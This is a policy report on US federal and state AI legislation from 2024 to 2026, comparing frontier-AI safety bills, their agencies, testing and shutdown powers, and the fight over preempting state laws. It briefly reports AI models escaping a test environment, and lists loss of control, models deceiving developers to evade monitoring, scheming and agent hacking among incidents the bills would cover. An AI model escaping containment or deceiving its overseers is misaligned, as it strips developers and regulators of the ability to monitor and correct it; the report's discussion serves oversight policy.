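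Both accounts are partly right. Cruz had explained his opposition in July, before the election, but the result gave him a strong reason not to compromise. Republicans had won the White House and the Senate, Cruz was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, and Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order. If Cruz waited a few weeks, he could write the bills himself. Young went too far in saying there had been no substantive objections, but Cruz's main complaints were about Biden's policies and what regulators might do later, not about any duty in the bill.

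The way Congress writes year-end bills also helped a few senators stop the package. Negotiators usually accept a measure from another committee's field only if that committee's leaders in both parties agree. As the senior Republican on Commerce, Cruz could therefore hold up the committee's AI bills even though several Republican members supported them. Sponsors who tried to attach their bills to must-pass legislation still had to satisfy the people who would have objected on the floor.

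The House published its own plan a week after Schumer's speech. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had set up a task force in February 2024 with 12 members from each party. Two Californians led it, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Its report of 17 December contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The task force wanted Congress to proceed in small steps and leave most regulation to the agencies that already oversee each industry. It also supported work on technical standards and evaluation, but did not propose a license for frontier models or a new AI regulator.

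The task force was closer to the Senate's roadmap than to Cruz, since it saw a useful role for government standards. But like Cruz, it preferred small steps, and it offered no text that supporters of a frontier-AI statute could use. Its report also came too late to influence that Congress, which had less than three weeks left.

Several of the Senate bills were reintroduced in the next Congress but made little progress. Luján reintroduced the TEST AI Act in May 2025, and Hickenlooper and Capito reintroduced the VET AI Act that July, exactly a year after the markup. Both went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. Legilist's *TEST AI Act of 2025* showed that bill still in committee in June 2026, and LegiScan's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* showed no movement on the VET AI Act by August. In 2026 Thune, by then majority leader, was working with Klobuchar on a new bill on frontier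 AI.

### Why the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed

In early December 2024, as the year-end talks were failing, the Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by unanimous consent. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows.

The bill nearly became law that month. Congressional leaders included it in a large government funding bill, but Trump and Musk attacked that bill for other reasons, and the shorter replacement left it out. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill in January 2025. The Senate passed it in February, again without objection, and the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, as Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* records.

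The harm was narrow and easy to describe. In his July 2024 statement, Cruz had used the bill as an example of what targeted AI legislation should look like. The act covers particular images and what people and platforms do with them, so members did not need to decide how dangerous AI might become or which models to regulate. States had also been passing laws against "revenge porn" for years, so Congress could extend a familiar idea to images made with AI.

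The victims could also describe the harm themselves. Elliston Berry was a 14-year-old in Texas when a classmate used AI to make fake nude images of her and shared them on Snapchat. She and her mother spent months trying to have the images removed, and told their story to Cruz and later to Congress. A member who opposed the bill would have had to explain that vote to families like hers. People who fear a future AI-assisted pandemic have no victims who can testify, so they have to rely on forecasts and experiments.

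Cruz's sponsorship also helped the bill, because he was the senator most able to block AI bills from the Commerce Committee. Klobuchar brought Democratic support. The Future of AI Innovation Act also had sponsors in both parties, but Cruz was not one of them, which helps explain why it did not advance and this bill did.

The White House helped too. Melania Trump, the president's wife, campaigned for the bill and met victims at the Capitol in March 2025. The next day the president told Congress he looked forward to signing it. His support gave House Republicans a reason to move quickly and assured them he would not veto the bill.

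It is hard to say how much each advantage contributed, but the DEFIANCE Act is a useful comparison because it addressed nearly the same harm and also had sympathetic victims and sponsors in both parties. Durbin first asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent in June 2024, but a single Republican objected, as Schumer complained in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Supporting Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The Senate passed it without objection the following month. The House then had more than five months to act but never voted on it, although Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez told Axios in December that House Republican leaders were committed to moving it.

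A narrow harm and visible victims were therefore not enough to get a bill through Congress. The comparison is imperfect because one bill lets victims sue and the other relies on prosecutors and federal regulators. Timing also mattered, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act failed to get a House vote in 2024 too. When it passed a few months later, the harm, the victims and the two lead sponsors were the same. The clearest changes were that the White House was actively supporting it, Cruz had become a committee chair and Congress had a full calendar ahead.

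The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour deadline would push platforms to remove lawful images without checking them, and that people could abuse the system to silence others. This was a free-speech objection, like Fischer's to the election bills, but no senator used it to block the final version. Defending the right to publish sexual images of private people is much less attractive than defending political speech. The election bills would also have applied to ads for and against the members voting on them.

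Large technology companies had little reason to fight the act either. Meta and Snap supported it, and many platforms already had procedures for removing such images. The act did not restrict how anyone trained or released a model. A law that could delay a frontier model would cost the developer far more, and to pass one, Congress would have to agree on a danger that experts still dispute.

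## What the frontier-AI bills would require

Members of both parties have written bills that would put binding safety duties on frontier developers. The bills with detailed public terms mostly cover the same models but differ over whether a model needs government approval before release, which department should be in charge, and who should do the testing. None had become law by December 2026.

### The main proposals

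In April 2024, a month before the Senate roadmap, four senators published a framework for what they called extreme AI risks, meaning biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and independent Angus King of Maine. A developer would have had to notify the government before training a frontier model and get a license before releasing it. License terms could vary with the model's risk, so anyone might be allowed to download a low-risk model, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers. The senators had not decided whether licenses would come from the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a body that coordinated existing ones.

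The senators chose Commerce when they turned the framework into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, also sponsored it. Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it expired two weeks later, when the Congress ended and he retired. It had no chance of passing in that time, but it is the most complete bill text for government review before release.

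In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a much narrower bill than their 2023 licensing framework. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department and require frontier developers to take part.

Two House bills followed on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped from a test environment. California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, and California Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Obernolte and Lieu had changed their positions considerably in 19 months. The House task force they led had proposed neither a license for frontier models nor a new regulator in 2024.

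The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June draft of nearly 300 pages. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the draft was not a final product, and they changed it considerably. A safety group had complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after seven weeks of revisions, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, which collects congressional press releases.

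In the Senate, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on their own bill. Reuters reported on 11 September 2026 that Senate negotiators wanted to give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan, summarizing the report, named the negotiators as Thune, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

The draft that Reuters described is almost certainly the Thune-Klobuchar bill. Four days later, Thune told reporters that he was still working on an AI bill with Klobuchar, and Roll Call noted that Cruz was working on it too. The same three senators were unlikely to be negotiating two frontier bills. Aides did say the bill built on the pair's 2024 legislation, which dealt with important uses of AI and contained no such duty of care, but sponsors can add new sections to an old bill.

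The table compares the proposals, with 10^26 again referring to training operations.

| Proposal | Models or developers covered | Main duties | Agency | Power to stop a model, and penalties | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework, April 2024 | Models above 10^26 that are general-purpose or meant for certain high-risk fields | Notice before training, safeguards, a license before release | Undecided | Government could refuse or limit a license | Published outline |
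| Romney bill (S. 5616), December 2024 | Similar models, if people in the US can use them | Government-designed test before release, mandatory security and red-team standards | Commerce | Government could ban a release; fines of up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | Sent to committee; expired in January 2025 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938), September 2025 | Models above 10^26 | Taking part in government tests, giving officials code and model weights on request | Energy | No release for developers that refuse to take part; fines of at least $1 million a day | Introduced; sponsors were still asking for a vote in September 2026 |
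| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | Models above 10^26, with more duties for bigger companies | Published safety frameworks, audits, outside verification, incident reports | Commerce | Temporary emergency orders; fines of up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order; up to 10 years in prison | In House committees as of September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | The most advanced systems | A working shutdown mechanism, incident reports | Homeland Security | Government could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model | Introduced |
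| Thune-Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Not public | Government could block an unsafe release; companies could go to court | Under negotiation, with no published text in mid-September |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, three from each party, and shows the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor, wanted a markup in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

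The Senate draft was no closer to a vote. Cruz had canceled a markup planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. On 15 September, Thune was still unsure whether his bill would get "any traction".

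In November, Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act, and an outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, appeared. The outline must become a bill before Congress can vote on it, and any bill still pending when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 will expire.

### Which developers would have to comply

The Romney, Hawley-Blumenthal and FRONTIER bills use a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as Biden's 2023 reporting rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also counts later work on a model, such as fine-tuning, so a company could not stay under the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

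Obernolte and Trahan then divide developers into three tiers according to their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

- **Frontier developers** are all companies that have trained, or begun training, a model above the threshold. They would have to publish a report on each new model by the time they released it. They would also have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident, such as stolen model weights, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.
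- **Large frontier developers** have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. They would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an outside auditor every year, register with Commerce and regularly report risks from models they used internally.
- **Very large frontier developers** have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. A licensed outside organization would have to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

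Florida Republican Scott Franklin, another sponsor, defended the tiers in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), saying the government should not regulate every AI developer the same way. That is reasonable, but the revenue test leaves a gap. In *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a critic of the June draft cited Safe Superintelligence, which had more than $3 billion in funding and no revenue. Under the July bill, such a company would have to report safety incidents but would not need a safety framework or an audit, however much it spent. Congress could fix this by counting companies that meet either the revenue test or the spending test.

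Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it. The Romney bill would have required Commerce to recommend threshold changes to Congress every two years, based on what models could do, but Congress would still have had to pass them.

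The bills also cover different risks. The Romney bill covers only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and it forbids officials to require tests for anything else. It therefore leaves out the loss of control that Yoshua Bengio and Malo Bourgon had warned about at the eighth forum. The FRONTIER Act includes models that escape control or do things that would be serious crimes if a person did them, but it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

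Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is the broadest. Their program would study "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, scheming by AI systems, attacks on critical infrastructure, and serious harm to civil liberties or competition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This list suits a research program better than a ban, since officials could hardly block a model just because it might reduce competition.

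### Disclosure or approval

The Romney bill comes closest to requiring approval. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to run a test designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and send in the results. The office could then review the model for up to 90 days and ban its release if the developer had not done enough about the risks.

The bill does not require a developer to wait for the review to finish before releasing a model. It prohibits release only after the office has banned the model, although the Commerce secretary could set timelines by regulation. This gap would matter most for open models, which a developer cannot recall after release.

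Opponents of approval fear that it would slow American companies and favor those that can afford to wait. The Romney bill's sponsors tried to address this by limiting the review to five kinds of threat, setting a deadline, and stating that new rules should not keep out new companies or make the United States lose its lead. The deadline protects developers from endless delay, but a short-staffed office might run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a different framework for testing before release, noting that such a requirement is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. The Romney bill would have authorized $50 million for the office, five times the maximum Congress allowed the AI Safety Institute for 2024.

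The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer would have to publish a framework explaining which model abilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and how it decides whether to release a model. Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, and a company that ignored its own framework would break the law. This improves on the voluntary policies that Anthropic and OpenAI described at the eighth forum, which they could drop at any time. A company could still rewrite its framework, as long as the new version met the minimum requirements and the company published its reasons within 30 days of a major change.

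The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from operating a frontier model unless it registers by filing a statement and paying a fee. This registration is not a license either, because the bill gives the Commerce Department no grounds to reject a complete application.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but objects that its oversight would begin too late. He wants records made as events happen and verified by truly independent people. The bill would require the largest developers and their verifiers to keep each assessment and its supporting material for five years. It has no similar rule for records of the daily decisions that lead up to a release, which investigators would probably want to see after an accident.

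Trahan answered the complaint that the bill is too weak at a gathering in Washington in September, saying it should "just be the start". The bill goes well beyond disclosure in one respect, as it would let the Commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce would have to justify the order in writing and renew it at least every 90 days, and the developer could challenge it in court.

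This would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would give companies some protection against improvised orders. The clause would probably not have covered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's 2026 threat against Anthropic, because he did not claim that Claude was about to cause a catastrophe.

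Hawley and Blumenthal chose a middle course, in which a developer would have to submit its model for testing before releasing it, but the model would not have to pass. The Energy Department would use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules. The obvious criticism is that officials could find a serious danger and have no power under the bill to stop the release. The sponsors see testing as a necessary first step. In a September letter to congressional leaders, they wrote that swarms of AI agents had recently hacked into public websites and that Congress could not wait much longer.

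The AI Kill Switch Act would apply later still, once a model was already dangerous. It would require companies to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Such controls would do little about a model that people had already downloaded, or that had copied itself elsewhere. Louisiana Republican John Kennedy planned a similar bill in the Senate, and Vermont independent Bernie Sanders had one to ban superintelligence, according to Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

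A duty of care, as in the Thune-Klobuchar draft, could apply at every stage of a model's life. Developers would have to work out what it required, and courts or regulators would judge them afterwards. The duty would adapt to new dangers better than a fixed list of tests, but a company could not be sure in advance that it had done enough. Its usefulness would depend on who could enforce it, which is not clear from the public accounts.

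### Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security

Commerce is the most common choice, partly because CAISI already tests models there. The department also promotes American business, so its leaders may be reluctant to stop a profitable product.

The Romney and FRONTIER bills would both create a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. Under the Romney bill, the under secretary would need Senate confirmation and would decide whether to ban a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary but would alone decide on emergency orders, and would never have to stop a model, even if experts advised it.

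Under the FRONTIER Act, the new under secretary would have to write several sets of rules within 180 days, license the outside verifiers and review every incident report. The act authorizes no money for this work, and the only fees it provides for cover the cost of registration. Without a separate appropriation, most of the law might not be carried out.

The case for the Energy Department is mostly technical. Its national laboratories have supercomputers, staff with security clearances and decades of experience with nuclear weapons, which makes them good places to test whether a model could help someone build such a weapon. Hawley and Blumenthal's program would start within 90 days and include classified tests. The department has less experience with consumer products or regulating software companies, but under the bill it would mainly run tests.

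Lieu and Moran chose the Department of Homeland Security, which protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The department is a plausible choice for handling an emergency but a weaker one for judging whether a complicated model is dangerous. Their bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). But consultation takes time, and a shutdown order is most useful in the first few hours.

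Trahan prefers Commerce because its work would be visible to the public, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Trump's 2026 testing framework, which the White House kept secret, somewhat supports her argument. But the most sensitive test results would have to stay secret in any department, and the FRONTIER Act lets companies redact their public reports to protect security or trade secrets. It may be best to let Energy and the intelligence agencies test models for weapons risks while Commerce writes the rules. The Romney bill came close to this by requiring eight agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, to work with the new office.

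### Who would do the testing

Stan reported that the main fight over the Senate draft was about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Some Republicans wanted industry to lead. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, for example, told Roll Call that companies should first work out how to regulate themselves, and that Congress could then put some of those rules into law.

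Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire their own auditors and verifiers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, a large developer's yearly auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework. A very large developer's verifier would also assess whether its safety practices were adequate, which matters because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

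The verifier's standard for "adequate" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a hard question for an outside organization to answer, and an odd one to leave to it. Nobody has a good method for weighing new medicines against a small chance of a pandemic, and a company can nearly always predict large benefits. Companies would find it harder to argue their way past a limit on the risk itself, which nuclear regulators use.

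A company that chooses and pays its own verifier will be tempted to choose a lenient one, as companies have sometimes done with accountants and credit rating agencies. The sponsors included several protections against this. Commerce would license verifiers and check that they were independent of the AI industry. If a model that a verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, Commerce would have to revoke the verifier's license unless the verifier showed that it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems.

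Other parts of the bill weaken that incentive. A verifier could be sued over a catastrophe only if someone died or was seriously injured and the plaintiff could prove willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". Without some protection, everyone might refuse the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt a small organization. But immunity for ordinary carelessness goes further than necessary, and Congress could cap damages instead.

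The market for verifiers barely exists. The duty to hire one would begin up to a year after Commerce licensed the first verifier able to do the work, so if none qualified, the duty would never begin. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the government should therefore do the checking at first and hand it over gradually if good private organizations appear. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, few enough for officials to assess directly, perhaps faster and more independently than private verifiers would.

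Hawley and Blumenthal would have the government do the testing from the start. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they wrote in their September letter. Companies could not choose their examiner, but officials would need access to some of the most valuable software in the world and would have to protect it from spies. Under the Romney bill, the government would write the test and grade the results, but the developer would run it. This would save officials time but depend on the developer running the test honestly.

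Any examiner Congress chooses will depend on employees to reveal what a company has hidden. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have protected whistleblowers across the AI industry, but the sponsors dropped this provision. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that an employee could confidentially report an incident to Commerce, but nothing in the bill would now stop the company from firing them if it found out. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, also wanted improvements but called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

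### A model that can hack

Suppose a company has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years, and has used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a new model. A few weeks before release, its staff discover that the model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids, and write programs to exploit them.

If the Romney bill were in force, the company would proceed as follows:

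1. It runs the government's test, which compares what attackers could do with the model to what they could already do without it. It sends the results to the Commerce office with a notice that it wants to release the model.
2. The office decides to review the model. It has 90 days to judge whether the company's safeguards, such as training the model to refuse hacking requests, are sufficient.
3. If they are not, the office can ban the release, and it must inform the company and explain why.
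4. The company can improve the safeguards and ask for another review, which may take another 90 days. It can also appeal to the Commerce secretary.

The release could therefore be delayed by more than six months. An executive who knowingly released the model despite a ban could go to prison for up to ten years.

The FRONTIER Act would put the same company in its top tier. The company would have to publish a report with the results of its risk assessment by the time it released the model, though it could redact details useful to hackers. If its own framework ruled out releasing such a model without better safeguards, the company would have to follow the framework. Otherwise, it could release the model unless the Commerce secretary intervened.

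If the outside verifier concluded that its earlier approval no longer held, it would have seven days to report this to the company and to Commerce. The company would have a week to say what it planned to do, and the verifier another week to judge the plan. The company could still release the model during those weeks.

If the verifier thought the risk was imminent, it would have to alert the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed. It could let some users, such as hospitals and power companies, keep using the model to repair their own systems. The Romney bill does not provide for this kind of partial release, which is a disadvantage when the same model ability helps both attackers and defenders.

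The company might argue in court that no attack was imminent. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk loosely, as one that is "present or impending", and a finished model with these abilities might qualify. If the secretary won, defying the order could cost the company up to $10 million a day. The ordinary fine of $1 million a day would be easier to ignore. The critic of the June draft calculated that a year of it would cost a company barely 1 percent of its revenue if it made $30 billion a year.

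If the company uses the model only for its own research and does not release it, the Romney bill's review would not apply, because that review begins when a developer wants to provide a model to others. The company would still have to meet the bill's security and red-team standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would continue to assess the model, the company would report on its internal risks, and the secretary could restrict the model's use.

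In an accident in July, OpenAI's models escaped during testing. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the escape within 72 hours as a loss of control. But the bill includes little about how developers must keep models contained, and Subramanyam wants to add language on containment before the committee votes.

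## State AI laws and the dispute over federal preemption

States acted on AI while the frontier bills were pending in Congress. All 50 states introduced AI legislation in 2025, and 38 adopted around 100 measures, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning House members. Many of these measures dealt with narrow subjects such as deepfakes and chatbots, but California and New York put safety duties on the companies that build frontier models, which Congress had never done.

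The state laws then made a federal law harder to write. When Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing plan in 2023, no state had rules on frontier AI. By the end of 2025, anyone who sponsored a frontier AI bill in Congress also had to decide whether it would preempt, or override, the states' rules.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's legislature passed its first bill on frontier AI models, SB 1047, in August 2024, three months after the Senate roadmap. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down and to have an outside audit every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government.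 Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, although Congress had passed nothing comparable.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones used in risky settings could be just as dangerous. But he wrote that California might well have to act alone if Congress did not act. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill from the same author, state senator Scott Wiener.

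SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal proposals, notes that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

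New York also softened its RAISE Act before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The final act still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and requires large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, which adds independent audits.

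Neither the California law nor the New York law lets officials stop the release of an AI model. Congress could therefore offer the public a safeguard that these states had not, which matters when judging what it might ask states to give up.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed. Many states, for example, require employers to pay more than the federal minimum wage. A federal ceiling prevents states from setting stricter rules. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 set national rules for commercial email and overrode a stricter California law that was about to take effect.

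If Congress gave AI developers 15 days to report a safety incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a federal floor, which allows stricter state rules, but not under a ceiling, which bars them. A moratorium would be more drastic than either because it would stop states from enforcing their laws even if Congress passed no replacement.

### How the moratorium lost by 99 votes to 1

House Republicans' 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium that, with some exceptions, would have stopped states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The bill contained no federal safety rules in exchange.

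IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* records an argument between Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later wrote a bill together. Obernolte warned that states that legislate first come to feel "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and then block a national law. Trahan replied that people expected Congress to rein in technology companies, not give them immunity. The history of data privacy legislation gave Obernolte's warning some support, since a bipartisan privacy bill stalled in 2022 after California's leaders objected that it would weaken their state's law.

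The budget bill appealed to supporters of the moratorium because the Senate could pass it with a simple majority. But Senate rules require the provisions of such a bill to deal mainly with spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz made the moratorium a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. A state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the money.

Several Republicans still objected, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. The exemption applied only if a law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics pointed out that a company could use this condition to challenge almost any law the compromise was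 supposed to protect. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying the language was not acceptable to the people who most needed protection.

She then joined Democrats in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether. According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), a handful of Republican dissenters was enough to defeat it because Democrats were united against it and the Republican majority was slim. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Thom Tillis casting the only vote to keep it.

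Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, cited the result in a letter to Schumer as evidence that large technology companies tend to lose when Congress votes in public. The vote is weaker evidence than its margin suggests, because Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he knew it would fail and went on supporting preemption. The dispute a day earlier, when a few Republicans held the deciding votes, better shows how divided the Senate was.

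### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders next tried to use the annual defense bill to pass preemption. News outlets reported on 17 November 2025 that House leaders were considering this, and President Trump publicly backed the idea a day later, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank. The Progressive Caucus voted by a supermajority to oppose any preemption language in the bill. On 26 November, a group of House members sent congressional leaders a letter opposing both the defense-bill plan and an executive order that Trump was preparing (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025).

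The leaders dropped the plan in early December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported that John Thune called it controversial and said "both sides are kind of dug in". Republicans needed Democratic votes in the Senate to pass preemption this way, but they had offered Democrats little in return.

Trump signed his order on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could also lose some broadband money, much as they would have under Cruz's moratorium. Trump also told his advisers to recommend legislation that would preempt state laws in conflict with his AI policy.

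A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Both arguments are difficult. Congress had passed no frontier-AI statute for SB 53 to conflict with. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states, which makes it harder to argue that a state AI law is invalid because of its effects elsewhere. A lawsuit can still worry a state that would rather not pay to defend its law, and a threat to withhold money can work without a court ruling.

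The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right that a president cannot erase these laws. Its claim that no agency can do so is too broad as a general rule, because an agency can override state law if Congress has given it that power. But Congress has not given any agency general authority over AI.

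The order did not stop New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later.

### The White House recommendation

The White House published its legislative recommendation on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens" and replace them with a minimally burdensome national standard, while leaving states some of their powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. As with Blackburn's compromise with Cruz, the main difficulty was that someone would have to decide which burdens were undue.

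Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that the technology industry and venture capitalists praised the plan, but lawmakers in states with leading AI laws criticized it. The plan put the administration in conflict with Republican states as well as Democratic ones. This conflict is awkward for a party that usually defends states' rights, and it helps explain why preemption kept losing Republican votes.

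### Three years, then three subjects

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, the first serious bipartisan attempt to combine preemption with safety duties. The bill would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people used AI and enforced general laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says that the time limit would force Congress to return to the subject.

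It was hard to tell which laws the clause would block, because development and use overlap. For example, a state law barring chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves would look like a rule about use, but a court might treat it as a rule about development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that courts would probably look at what a law did, not at its label. He pointed to a Supreme Court decision that struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. The ban applied to sales, but in effect it regulated slaughterhouses in a way that federal law did not let states do. On this reading, the draft would have blocked many more laws than those on frontier safety. The laws he listed as at risk included a Texas law against developing AI to produce child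 sexual abuse material.

Trahan faced a backlash at home in Massachusetts, where Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) described the reaction as a preview of what other liberal Democrats would face if they worked with Republicans on the issue.

The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft in July, has a narrower preemption clause with no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how companies manage those risks, or incident reporting. Other laws, including those that protect children, would remain in force. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

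The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that go beyond the federal act, or only those that states adopt after it passes. On the second reading, SB 53 would survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office supports the first reading, since it names the California, New York and Illinois measures as the clause's targets. But a court would start with the bill's wording, so the sponsors should clarify the term there.

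*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text from Trahan's office, does not include shutdown mechanisms or whistleblower protections among the three subjects it preempts. A state could therefore probably still require a shutdown mechanism, as SB 1047 would have done, even though it could not require a company to publish a safety plan. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, which is useful because the federal bill has none.

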